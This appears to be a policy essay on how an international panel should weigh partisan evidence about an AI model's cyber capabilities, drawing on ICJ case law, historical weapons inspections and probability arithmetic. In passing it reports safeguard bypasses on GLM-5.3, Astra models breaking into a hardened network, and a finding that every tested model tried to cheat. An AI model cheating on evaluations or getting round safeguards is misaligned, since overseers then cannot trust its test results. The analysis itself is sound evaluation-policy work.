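Several parties with different interests tested GLM-5.3 in the autumn of 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, which sells competing models, reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. It also cites CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute then found the model more than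 twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial reason to call a free rival dangerous, but the Japanese result doesn't depend on Anthropic's.

American politicians have changed their message about Chinese models. In 2025 Lutnick stressed the models' weakness, a message that encourages customers to buy American. In late 2026 a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China warned that the models were no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity, a message that supports restrictions. The investigation's report bases this warning on Anthropic's test and CAISI's, so a panel that had already read those two should not count the report as a third piece of evidence.

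### What a government chooses to publish

CAISI has published findings that favour Chinese developers. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and none of the publicly available attacks it tried hijacked GLM-5.2. An agency that wrote only what its government wanted would probably have left these findings out.

CAISI's choice of which models to assess is less balanced. On NIST's news page, every capability assessment of a named model since June 2025 concerns a Chinese one, although the page is incomplete and omits the Kimi K2 report. CAISI's reports use American models as the standard that Chinese models fail to meet. CAISI also has voluntary agreements to test American developers' models, and a panel judging an American model would want to know what those tests found.

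Officials above the laboratory can also control what it publishes. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put a new executive order into effect. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to allow the research to be published (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI released its GLM-5.2 report the following month, so any pause was short or partial.

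In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had lost two directors in four months and had stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship (Khanna 2026). As a member of the opposition, he had a reason to make this sound bad, but CAISI's own reports support the second complaint. CAISI measured censorship in the DeepSeek models in 2025 and in Kimi K2, while its reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no such results.

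China's government has the opposite interest, and much of what it says publicly about the gap comes through state media. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. That doesn't contradict a lag of several months, because the figure measures a difference in scores, not time. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro trails the much stronger GPT-5.5 by three points or fewer on every mathematics test and by 39 points on hacking. Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) replies to American claims that Chinese developers copied American models, but it offers only expert opinion and no test results.

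In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which the Chinese state backs, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a study of leading models' dangerous abilities. It placed no model over its "red lines". That result raises the same questions as CAISI's about who chose the tests, how hard the testers tried, and what they left unpublished.

A Chinese test of an American model is harder to interpret because the tester may have less access. CAISI could download the Chinese models and run them on its own servers, and it got American models with some safeguards switched off. If a Chinese laboratory had to use the public version of an American model, the model would refuse some requests, and the laboratory might report a low score even if it wanted a high one.

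Rankings also go out of date quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index kept by the company Artificial Analysis, and ninth by September. It fell because other companies had released better models.

### A British test of an American company's claim

Rivalry is less obvious in the UK institute's work on OpenAI's models. In December 2026, after two Astra models broke into its hardened network, the institute said the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

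The result is relevant mainly to one of OpenAI's two conditions for that rating, attacking a hardened target. The models did original security research to get in, but no defenders were trying to stop them, and a set-up error had given them more initial access than the institute intended. The test didn't check the other condition, about unknown flaws in many systems.

Britain has no obvious reason to want an American company's model rated above a danger threshold. But its institute depends on developers for early access, and agreeing with a company about its own model puts little strain on that relationship. If OpenAI had rated the model below Critical and the institute had publicly disagreed, that would have been stronger evidence of independence. The institute has published unwelcome findings before, including its July report that every model it checked had tried to cheat. It has also reported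 on several developers' models, and in the spring it found that recent gains in cyber skill were not confined to one company's models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### Iraq's tubes and the Niger letters

Governments made technical accusations against each other long before AI, and some of those accusations were later checked independently. In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Part of the evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which CIA analysts thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets. The Secretary of State, Colin Powell, cited the tubes as evidence to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

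Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had returned to Iraq in November 2002. They visited workshops, examined the rocket designs and purchase records, and interviewed the people involved. On 7 March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq meant the tubes for anything but rockets.

ElBaradei also dismissed letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The United States had obtained copies in October 2002 but didn't give them to the IAEA until February 2003. The agency compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and concluded within weeks that they were forgeries. Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* that one letter, dated 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

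The United States and its allies invaded later that month. In 2004 the American-led team that searched the country afterwards reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

The inspectors exposed the weak claims because they could handle the tubes and read the letters, while the Security Council had seen only a government's account of them. Experts inside the US government had already raised the most useful technical objection, so a panel should ask a state for its experts' dissents along with its conclusion.

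Inspectors can also be wrong in the other direction. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA mainly visited sites that Iraq had declared, and it missed a large secret weapons programme. Its clean reports from those years were weak evidence because it hadn't searched thoroughly. A low score on an AI test is weak evidence for the same reason if the testers made little effort to find out what the model could do.

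### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal poisons in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos had said that aircraft released a yellow substance and that people then fell ill and died. An American university laboratory had found the poisons in a sample of leaves and twigs from Cambodia.

A group of UN experts investigated the allegations but couldn't get into Laos or Cambodia, so it interviewed refugees in Thailand. In 1982 it reported that it could neither prove the allegations nor dismiss the circumstantial evidence.

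Outside scientists made more progress because samples of the yellow spots had reached several laboratories. British government scientists noticed that the spots contained a lot of pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, Thomas Seeley, a bee expert, and their colleagues argued that the spots were bee droppings. The pollen grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them. On a trip to Thailand in 1984, the researchers saw wild honeybees release showers of yellow droppings and were caught in one.

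The chemical evidence also weakened when laboratories run by the British government and the US Army failed to find the poisons in the samples they tested. American officials who went back to the witnesses found that many accounts were second-hand or had changed. Julian Robinson, Jeanne Guillemin and Meselson described these results in *Yellow Rain: The Story Collapses* (1987), drawing partly on documents the US government had released.

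The US government never withdrew the charge, and some analysts still defend parts of it. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer argued in 2007 that the evidence as a whole pointed to real attacks in some places. The bee explanation accounts for the yellow spots, so they are not evidence of an attack, but it doesn't rule out that people in Laos were gassed.

Ordinary scientific controls would have helped much earlier. If the first investigators had collected leaves from places where nobody reported an attack, they might have found the same spots there. A panel can ask State B whether the ministry ran a similar control by testing older models that everyone agrees are below the threshold. If those models pass as well, the test is probably too easy.

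### How inspectors use a state's intelligence

An inspectorate can't ignore what member states tell it, because they may have satellites, informants and intercepted documents that it lacks. The IAEA treats such material as a reason to investigate. It compares the information with its own inspection results, satellite pictures, public records and other states' reports, and asks the accused state to explain.

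Information from governments sometimes holds up under scrutiny. In November 2011 the IAEA told its governing board that it had information from more than ten member states about possible Iranian work on nuclear weapons. It judged the information credible overall because the technical details, names and dates were consistent with each other and with what the agency had learned for itself. The states' reports would have been much weaker evidence if they had all come from one informant, so an inspectorate has to trace where each state got its information.

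Iran said much of the material was forged. The IAEA had complained earlier that some of the states that supplied the material wouldn't let the agency show it to Iran, which made the allegations harder to discuss. State A would face the same problem answering a secret test, because it couldn't point out a bad prompt, the wrong model version or a marking error that it had never seen.

The panel could treat the report from State B's ministry similarly, by identifying the exact model the ministry tested, finding out whether the private tests were separate or shared questions and software, and having its own experts repeat the most important test. It should do the same with State A's laboratory, and ask for any internal analysis that put the model above the threshold. Courts have their own rules for evidence from state officials, but once the panel's experts have repeated a test, its credibility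 depends much less on which official vouched for it. If State B refuses to let anyone repeat its test, the panel can still use the report to decide what to investigate, but it shouldn't count the report as an independent measurement.

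## How do courts weigh evidence from a party with a stake?

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) settles legal disputes between states, so most of its evidence comes from a party to the case. The court rarely excludes that evidence, and its judges decide how far to believe each item. They have explained their reasoning in judgments going back to 1949, and a panel deciding between State A and State B could adopt much of their method.

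### Ministers who testify for their own side

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and supporting armed rebels. The United States disputed the Court's jurisdiction, lost on that point, and took no part in the rest of the case. Its Secretary of State had already sworn a written statement. Nicaragua later called two members of its government as witnesses, and the two sides' accounts contradicted each other on certain facts.

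The ICJ (1986) noted that courts usually give extra credit to a witness with nothing to gain or lose from the outcome, and to whatever a party says against its own interest. It therefore kept the parts of the ministers' evidence that hurt their own country or that nobody disputed, and treated the rest "with great reserve", because a minister whose country is in court over an armed conflict will probably avoid saying anything that harms its case. The judges added that they weren't questioning anyone's honesty.

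Under this approach, different parts of one document can deserve different weight. Suppose the developer's report concludes that its model is below the cyber threshold, but an appendix mentions that the testers ran out of time while scores were still rising. The panel should give more weight to the appendix than to the conclusion.

The judges were also careful not to read too much into an admission. In October 1983, nine days after an attack on oil tanks at the Nicaraguan port of Corinto, a reporter asked President Reagan whether it was proper for the CIA to help plan such attacks. Reagan defended covert action in general and declined to discuss specific operations. The Court treated this as an admission that the United States had something to do with the attack, but not as an admission that American personnel had taken part.

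Nicaragua also argued that the United States had admitted everything by pleading self-defence, since there is no need to justify something you didn't do. The Court replied that the United States had never listed the acts it was defending, so its plea showed that it was responsible for some of the activities but not which ones. Similarly, a developer might tell the panel that its safeguards would stop any attacker, whatever the model could do without them. The developer wouldn't be conceding that the model is over the threshold.

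Witnesses can also mix what they saw with what they believe. The ICJ refused to treat a witness's opinion about what had probably happened as proof, and it gave little weight to hearsay. An engineer's account of watching a model break into a test network is direct evidence, unlike a vice-president's report of hearing that the model is "nowhere near" dangerous.

### The attack on Kitona

The ICJ applied a fuller set of rules in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), in which the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of invading it. The judges said they would be cautious with material that was prepared specially for the case or came from a single source. They preferred evidence from the time of the events, given by people with direct knowledge. They also gave weight to evidence that no impartial person had challenged before the case began, and to testimony that skilled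 judges had already tested by cross-examination.

One of the DRC's claims was that Ugandan and Rwandan troops had seized Kitona, a military base about 1,800 km from the Ugandan border, as part of a plan to overthrow the Congolese president. It said the troops boarded airliners in the east of the country on 4 August 1998 and flew to the base. Uganda said that none of its soldiers were there. The judges went through the evidence piece by piece.

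| Evidence | What the Court found wrong with it |
| --- | --- |
| Accounts by captured soldiers, including Ugandans | The DRC mentioned them but never produced them |
| Interview with a Congolese airline pilot | An official of the Service for the Military Detection of Unpatriotic Activities conducted it after the DRC had filed its case |
| Statement by the pilot of a hijacked plane | It dated from October 1998, but nobody explained how or in what circumstances the pilot gave it |
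| Video of an alleged Ugandan prisoner | It had no translation and no known origin, and nothing placed the man at Kitona |
| Sworn statement by Uganda's army chief of staff that no such prisoner existed | Uganda obtained it for the case from a senior officer |
| Press articles | They relied on one news agency, on an interested source or on no named source, and they disagreed about how many troops were there |
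| A captured tank | The DRC and Rwanda used the same type |

The DRC's earlier documents also contradicted its claim. In September 1998 the DRC had told the UN Security Council that 800 soldiers from Rwanda carried out the operation, and a government white paper blamed Rwandans too. The Court decided the DRC hadn't proved that Uganda took part.

The judges found that the airline pilot's interview was unlikely to be impartial. They added that even a flawless interview couldn't have proved that Ugandans landed at Kitona, because the pilot described seeing them at a hotel. A panel should likewise check whether a test bears on the disputed ability before arguing about who paid for the test. If State B's ministry showed only that the model can explain known software flaws, its report wouldn't prove that the model can attack a hardened target unaided, even if the ministry had no stake in the result.

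The ICJ reached a firmer conclusion about the eastern towns of Beni, Bunia and Watsa, where Uganda's own evidence helped to establish the facts. The commander of the Ugandan forces had described the capture of Beni under oath to the Porter Commission, an inquiry that Uganda set up under a retired British judge. The court noted that sources gave three different dates for the capture of Watsa, between 24 and 29 August, but it had no doubt that Ugandan troops took the town. When a panel is deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, small disagreements likewise matter only if they affect the answer. If three teams score the model at 71%, 74% and 76% and the threshold is 50%, the panel doesn't have to decide which score is right.

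### Source, process and character

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the Court summarised its practice in three factors. The first is the source of the evidence, which may be partisan or neutral. The second is how the evidence was produced, which could range from an anonymous press report to a careful inquiry like a trial. The third is the character of the evidence, such as whether it is a statement against interest or a fact that both sides accept.

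Evidence from a partisan source can be reliable if it was gathered through a good process. Uganda had created the Porter Commission to investigate its own army, so the commission's report would have been suspect if judged only by its source. The International Court of Justice relied on the report because experienced judges had questioned the people involved and both states accepted its credibility. A developer's internal test could earn similar trust if outsiders had questioned the testers and checked their logs.

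But the Court doesn't always examine the process closely. Michael Becker, a legal scholar, has criticised it for relying on reports by UN fact-finders without asking how they chose their witnesses, handled conflicting accounts or ruled out other explanations. The judges often distrust witness statements that a party has collected, but they seem to drop those doubts when similar statements appear in a UN report, even though nobody has cross-examined the witnesses.

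In the Congo case, the judges dismissed some of the press articles on Kitona because they all came from one news agency. But when they found that Ugandan forces had committed massive human rights violations elsewhere, they relied on agreement between reports from the UN and other organisations, without establishing whether those reports drew on the same sources. They also called a news service "an interested source" without explaining why. Becker's criticism means that a reader can't tell how well the evidence supported these findings, not that the findings were wrong.

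Becker suggests calling the fact-finders to testify about their methods. A panel could similarly call AI testers to explain why they gave the model ten attempts or threw out a run. A report that describes evidence its authors rejected would also be more convincing, because it shows how they applied their own standards.

### Has the Court become stricter?

In *Ukraine v. Russia* (2024), the Court examined a little more closely how outsiders knew what they reported. It was cautious about UN findings on violence in Crimea because the monitors had no access to the territory. It also declined to rely on a UN committee's concern about damage to cultural sites, noting that the committee hadn't used first-hand evidence or decided whether the reports it had received were accurate. For most of the judgment, though, it accepted UN reports without much discussion of their methods.

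The Gambia accused Myanmar at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026), a blog post written before the judgment, noted that the judges had no earlier criminal verdicts to rely on, as they had for the massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia. They depended heavily on two UN bodies, a fact-finding mission and an investigative mechanism known as the IIMM.

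Myanmar objected that the fact-finding mission's reports relied on anonymous witnesses, according to the legal website Just Security. Christopher Staker, who led Myanmar's legal team, also objected that judges couldn't assume a campaign group's report proved the facts for which The Gambia cited it, Courthouse News reported.

In November 2026 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that Myanmar had committed genocide. Its judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* has 24 paragraphs on outside fact-finding, with separate parts on the UN fact-finding mission and the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). In the Congo case, the judges set out their whole approach to evidence in five paragraphs. The IIMM's *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* reports that the judges gave considerable weight to the IIMM's witness statements and six of its analytical reports because its methods were demanding.

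If that is right, the Court has moved towards what Becker wanted. But the mechanism has an interest in saying so, because the judgment reflects well on its work. It also chose which material to share from a much larger collection, partly to protect witnesses, though it gave the selection to both sides and describes it as representative. A panel that received a similar selection of test results could ask its own experts to review the rest in private and check that the selection was representative.

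### Each side brings its own scientists

Courts find it harder to compare scientific studies than eyewitness accounts, because a judge often can't see which of the researchers' choices affected the results. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Argentina said a large pulp mill on Uruguay's side of the river was polluting the water, and Uruguay denied it. Both states submitted thousands of pages of evidence, much of it from scientists they had hired.

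The judges declined to discuss in general how reliable or independent each side's experts were. They said it was their own job to consider all the evidence and decide which facts it established, then went through the alleged pollutants one at a time. Argentina blamed the mill for a growth of algae in February 2009, for example, but the Court wasn't satisfied that the mill had caused it. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform and consult Argentina properly, but it did not find that the mill had caused pollution in breach of the treaty. Some of the data behind its conclusion on pollution came from Uruguay's own environmental regulator and from consultants to the international lender that helped finance the mill.

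The scientists had spoken as members of each state's legal team, so the other side couldn't cross-examine them. The Court said it would have been more useful to hear them as expert witnesses. Two dissenting judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, were much more critical. They argued that the Court couldn't properly assess such complex science by itself, and that it should have appointed independent experts or had the parties' experts questioned in court. They also warned against consulting experts privately, since the parties would never learn what those experts had said.

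I think the dissenters were right, at least for disputes that depend on how a study was done. The majority could say which side had failed to prove its case, but it was less able to say whether the facts were against that side or the studies were inadequate, which a scientist could have tried to find out.

 

The Court's later practice shows that questioning experts can produce evidence against the party that called them. In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling in the Antarctic, both sides called experts and cross-examined them. Japan's expert said that Japanese scientists hadn't always explained clearly how they decided how many whales to kill for research, which helped Australia argue that the programme wasn't really scientific. In 2020 the Court appointed four experts of its own to help estimate what Uganda owed the DRC.

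Appointing experts isn't always practical. In the Nicaragua case, the judges considered an independent inquiry but thought it would probably have to visit several countries, including the United States, which was not taking part in the proceedings. An AI panel has an easier task because its experts could test the model on a secure computer in one place, though they would still need the company or State A to give them access to the model.

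### What silence can prove

If a party withholds evidence that it could have produced, a court may infer that the evidence would have hurt that party. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. The International Court of Justice can ask a state to produce documents, and its statute requires it to take formal note of a refusal, but it can't send anyone to collect them. A treaty panel would probably have the same weakness.

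The leading case is *Corfu Channel* (1949). In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain couldn't prove directly that Albania had known about the mines, because any witnesses or records were likely to be in Albania. The judges said a state in this position may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the facts fit together and leave no reasonable doubt. They didn't presume Albania was guilty just because it controlled the coast.

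The circumstantial evidence in that case was strong. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and Court-appointed naval experts who visited the area concluded that Albanian lookouts keeping a normal watch would have noticed anyone laying the mines. The Court held that Albania must have known about the minelaying. A witness also repeated what other people had said about where the mines came from, but the Court called those statements allegations rather than conclusive evidence.

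The Court asked Britain for naval orders that might have shown whether its ships had passed through the channel peacefully or to threaten Albania. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The judges said they couldn't draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the actual events supported. They looked instead at how the ships behaved, noting for instance that their guns were in the normal peacetime position, and decided that the passage was lawful.

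The judges gave Britain latitude because Albania controlled the evidence, yet they let Britain keep its own orders secret. One difference is that they had other good evidence about the ships. Similarly, if the developer refused to release its internal emails, the panel could still learn what the model can do by testing it. If the developer also refused to provide the model, the panel would have no substitute, and the refusal should count more against it.

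The Court was just as cautious in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. Serbia had handed over minutes of its top defence council with passages blacked out, citing military secrecy. Bosnia wanted the full versions, which it thought would show how closely Serbia had controlled Bosnian Serb forces. The Court didn't order Serbia to produce them, saying Bosnia already had extensive documents, including the records of an international criminal tribunal. It acknowledged Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions from Serbia's refusal, but the judgment doesn't show that it drew any. It found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica and to punish those responsible.

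Al-Khasawneh, then the Court's vice-president, dissented. He argued that Serbia's refusal should have made it easier for Bosnia to prove its case. Otherwise, a state that hides damaging documents may do better than one that produces them. But a state may withhold documents to protect real military information, and judges who infer too readily that it is hiding damaging evidence would punish it for keeping legitimate secrets. It would probably be fairest for a neutral expert to read the passages in private before the judges infer anything.

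Trade tribunals have faced a similar problem with business secrets. In 1999 Canada refused to give a World Trade Organization panel details of the financing for an aircraft sale. The organisation's Appellate Body confirmed that a panel may draw an adverse inference from such a refusal. It let stand the panel's decision not to draw one, but said it might have decided differently. An AI developer would probably cite business secrecy too, so the treaty should specify how its panel can inspect secret material and what happens if a party refuses to provide it.

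In the Myanmar case, the ICJ discussed the state's lack of cooperation when weighing the evidence. It had ordered Myanmar in 2020 to preserve evidence, and according to the IIMM, the court found in its final judgment that Myanmar had violated that order. A panel would need to issue a similar order at the start, because the developer might delete the disputed model version or its test logs before anyone could examine them.

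A refusal to produce evidence also can't prove more than the evidence itself could have shown. If the developer withheld the transcripts of one cyber test, the panel could infer that the model did better on that test than the report suggests, but not that the model can design biological weapons.

### Should it matter who paid, or when the work began?

US courts have dealt more directly with research that a party paid for. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. An appeals court reduced the award to $2.5 billion, and Exxon appealed to the Supreme Court.

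In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), Exxon challenged a punitive damages award before the Supreme Court. Researchers had given the same imaginary cases to many mock jurors and found that they suggested very different sums. This research could have helped Exxon argue that the award was arbitrary, but the Court declined to rely on it, explaining in footnote 17 that Exxon had partly funded it.

The footnote is attractive because it stops a company from paying for academic articles and then citing them in its appeal. William Freudenburg, a sociologist whom Exxon had approached, had warned that a company can influence research without corrupting anyone, by choosing which scholars and questions to fund. A judge may find nothing wrong with any of the resulting articles.

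But the Court rejected the research without identifying a fault in it. The footnote also doesn't distinguish between a study to which the company gave a little money and one it controlled from start to finish. Bero wanted reviewers of drug trials to count company funding as a risk of bias, which would still have left the trials in the review. A strict rule against research funded by a party would also exclude results that hurt the funder, which courts usually find especially credible. If an Exxon-funded study had found that juries were consistent, Exxon's funding would have been a reason to believe it.

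The footnote made little difference to the outcome. The justices could ignore the Exxon-funded research because they had other data, which they used to conclude that punitive awards were too unpredictable. They cut this one to about $508 million. The treaty panel would have much less evidence from other sources.

The appeals court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995) paid more attention to when the research was done. Two boys had been born with limb defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and their families sued the maker. The Supreme Court had told judges to check that scientific testimony was reliable and had sent the case back for the appeals court to do so.

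Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the appeal court, considered it very significant whether an expert's testimony grew out of research done independently of the lawsuit. Being paid to testify was not in itself a reason to doubt an expert, since few people do it for free. But research that began before anyone needed a particular answer is harder to tailor to a case. None of the families' experts had published work on Bendectin in a scientific journal, even though the litigation had gone on for years. Some had reanalysed other people's data and found a link to birth defects that the original studies hadn't. The court upheld the decision in favour of the drug's maker.

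Under this ruling, an expert could still show that research done for a lawsuit was sound, for instance by publishing it in a peer-reviewed journal or by explaining the method precisely and pointing to an objective source that supported it. An adjudicator could use this test more easily than Exxon's footnote because it gives a party a way to repair weak evidence.

The test favours whoever could do research first. A drug company has laboratories and studies its product before selling it, while an injured family may have no reason to look for an expert until someone is harmed. The developer has a similar advantage over State B, which might not have tested the model at all if it hadn't suspected a violation. Early research isn't necessarily neutral either, because a company can expect a dispute long before it begins. A developer that knows the treaty's threshold has a reason to want low scores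 from the first day of testing.

Kozinski also recognised that some sciences, such as fingerprint analysis, exist largely for use in court, so it would make little sense to discount them for that reason. Tests of whether a model has crossed a threshold may be similar, because few people would have any other reason to measure so carefully whether a model can attack a hardened network. The panel shouldn't penalise a good test just because somebody designed it to settle the dispute.

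### Applying the rules to States A and B

The Court's three factors give the panel a way to sort the four items in front of it.

| Item | Source | Process to check | What would deserve the most weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's report (below the threshold) | Company with a stake | Whether the company wrote it before the dispute and kept the logs | Successful attacks, partial successes and the staff's own doubts |
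| State A's test (below) | Official body of a party | Whether the laboratory ran the tests itself or relied on the company's results | Any high score, and any expert who disagreed with the conclusion |
| State B's report (above) | Official body of the accuser | Whether the ministry ordered the tests for this case and will let the panel see them | Any tests that the model failed |
| Outside team's test (above) | No known stake | Whether the team kept transcripts and ran the model itself | Transcripts of the successful attacks |

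Suppose the developer wrote its report a year before the dispute. The report would deserve more weight than one prepared for the panel, but its conclusion would still suit the company. An internal message from the same month, in which an engineer wrote that the model "usually gets in if we give it another day", would deserve even more weight, because it comes from someone with direct knowledge and hurts the company. The panel would still want to know which network the engineer meant and whether the model had help.

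State A's test adds little if its laboratory only reviewed the developer's data. Both items would then come from one source, like the press articles about Kitona, and the panel should count them as one piece of evidence. If the laboratory ran its own tests, the panel should question the people who ran them. A minister appearing in their place can explain State A's position but probably can't say why the testers stopped after five attempts.

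State B can ask for some latitude under *Corfu Channel*, because the company controls the model and State A can decide whether to make the company cooperate. State B could then rely on circumstantial evidence, such as the model's success on related tasks or a sudden tightening of the company's security. But this latitude doesn't excuse State B from showing its private tests, which it controls. If it refuses even a confidential inspection, the panel may suspect that the tests are weaker than the ministry claims.

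The outside team comes closest to the Court's disinterested witness, but the panel should check whether it has a stake. A grant from State B's government, or from one of the developer's competitors, would give the team an interest in a high score. If there is no such tie, the panel's main concern would be how much the team could observe. The lack of access that made the Court cautious about Crimea matters less here, since the team ran the model itself and got a high score despite its limited access. The transcripts would show whether the model broke into the network or found the answer some other way.

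The panel might still find that State B hasn't proved its case, as the DRC failed to prove its claim about Kitona. That would mean only that the evidence was insufficient. If the panel wrote instead that the model was below the threshold, it would be treating State B's insufficient evidence as proof about the model, and the developer could quote that finding to the next regulator.

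## How large should the discount be?

The judges in the Nicaragua case treated the ministers' evidence "with great reserve" but didn't say how far they discounted it. They could leave this vague because they had other evidence. The panel judging between State A and State B has four reports that contradict each other, so it matters whether the developer's report keeps most of its weight, some of it or none. The panel can use probability theory to work this out. The inputs in the examples below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for tests of dangerous capabilities.

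### One developer, two possible reports

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Take the claim that the model is over the threshold. Suppose that an honest developer's test says "below" 20% of the time when the model is over, because testers don't always get the best out of a model, and 90% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio of a "below" report is then

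0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22.

The panel multiplies its earlier odds by this number. If it began with a 50% chance that the model is over, or odds of 1 to 1, the odds fall to 0.22 to 1, a probability of 18%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer would have reported "below" whatever the truth, perhaps by choosing a weak set-up and stopping early. The panel has to average over the two possibilities:

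chance of "below" if the model is over = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60

chance of "below" if it isn't = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

The ratio is now 0.63, and the probability that the model is over falls only to 39%. If the developer was certain to say "below", the report doesn't change the panel's starting estimate of 50%.

*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) sets out the general version of this calculation. The decision-maker lists each side's explanations for the evidence, weights each by how plausible it was beforehand, and adds up the results for each side. If someone later points out a missing explanation, such as a test of the wrong model version, the decision-maker gives it a weight and scales the others down.

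| Chance that the developer would say "below" regardless | Probability that the model is over, after "below" | Probability that the model is over, after "above" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 18% | 89% |
| 10% | 24% | 89% |
| 25% | 30% | 89% |
| 50% | 39% | 89% |
| 75% | 45% | 89% |
| 100% | 50% | This developer never says "above" |

The last column doesn't change because a developer that would report "below" regardless of the results would never report "above". The slant makes "above" reports rarer, but by the same proportion whether or not the model is over the threshold, so it cancels out of the ratio. The panel should therefore discount the developer's "below" reports heavily and its "above" reports hardly at all, rather than apply one discount to each source.

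This holds only if the developer has no incentive to overstate. OpenAI, for example, had commercial reasons to present Astra as formidable. If there were a 20% chance that a developer would announce "above" for the publicity, its "above" report would raise the probability to 75% instead of 89%.

Most of the loss in the middle column comes from the chance that a dangerous model gets a "below" report. A 50% chance of slanting triples that figure, from 20% to 60%, but barely changes it for a safe model. So the panel should ask how likely it would be to see this same report if the model *were* over the threshold.

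A better test doesn't help much either. Even if the developer's test never made a mistake when run honestly, a 50% chance of slanting would mean that a "below" report still left a 33% chance that the model is over. Keeping the imperfect test but halving the chance of slanting would leave a 30% chance. D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, makes a related point about criminal evidence. Ten independent clues with a likelihood ratio of 10 each are formally equal to one clue with a ratio of ten billion, but D'Agostini would trust the ten clues more because somebody may have misreported or fabricated the single one.

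The same calculation applies in the opposite direction to State B. If there is a 50% chance that its ministry would have said "above" regardless, its report raises the probability from 50% to only 62%. Multiplying the two discounted ratios, 0.63 for the developer and 1.64 for State B, gives 1.03, so the two reports together put the panel's probability at 51%.

### When the reports give scores

A yes-or-no report throws away information, since a score of 10% and a score of 49% are both "below 50%". Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, offer a method for combining numerical results from studies that may be biased. (Rebecca Turner, the lead author, is not the Turner who compared antidepressant trials with the FDA's files.)

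When researchers pool studies, they usually give each one a weight of 1/se², where se is its standard error. A large study has a small standard error and so a lot of weight. The trouble is that a large study can be precisely wrong. Turner and colleagues therefore add the uncertainty about bias to the uncertainty from chance. In a simplified form, the weight becomes

weight = 1 / (se² + τ²),

where τ is how far the bias might plausibly push the result, expressed as a standard deviation. (Turner and colleagues use τ for something else, the variation between studies that remains unexplained after the adjustment.)

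Suppose the developer reports a score of 30 with a standard error of 2, and the panel thinks the developer's choices could have moved it by about 6 points. The outside team reports 45 with a standard error of 5, and the panel assumes this score is unbiased.

| | Score | Weight if the panel ignores bias | Weight if it allows for bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | 30 | 1/2² = 0.25 | 1/(2² + 6²) = 0.025 |
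| Outside team | 45 | 1/5² = 0.04 | 1/5² = 0.04 |
| Pooled score | | 32 | 39 |

The discount moves the model's pooled score from below the threshold of 35 to above it. The developer's result had about six times the weight of the outside team's, and now has less weight than the outside team's. The pooled score's standard error also doubles from about 1.9 to 3.9, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 32 to 47 and still includes scores below the threshold.

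Turner and colleagues also shift each result by the expected size of its bias, a step this example leaves out. A τ of 6 alone treats the developer as equally likely to have overstated or understated the score, which makes little sense when the developer benefits from a low score. If the panel expects an understatement of 5 points, it should first correct the developer's score to 35, which raises the pooled score to 41.

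### Where the bias figures come from

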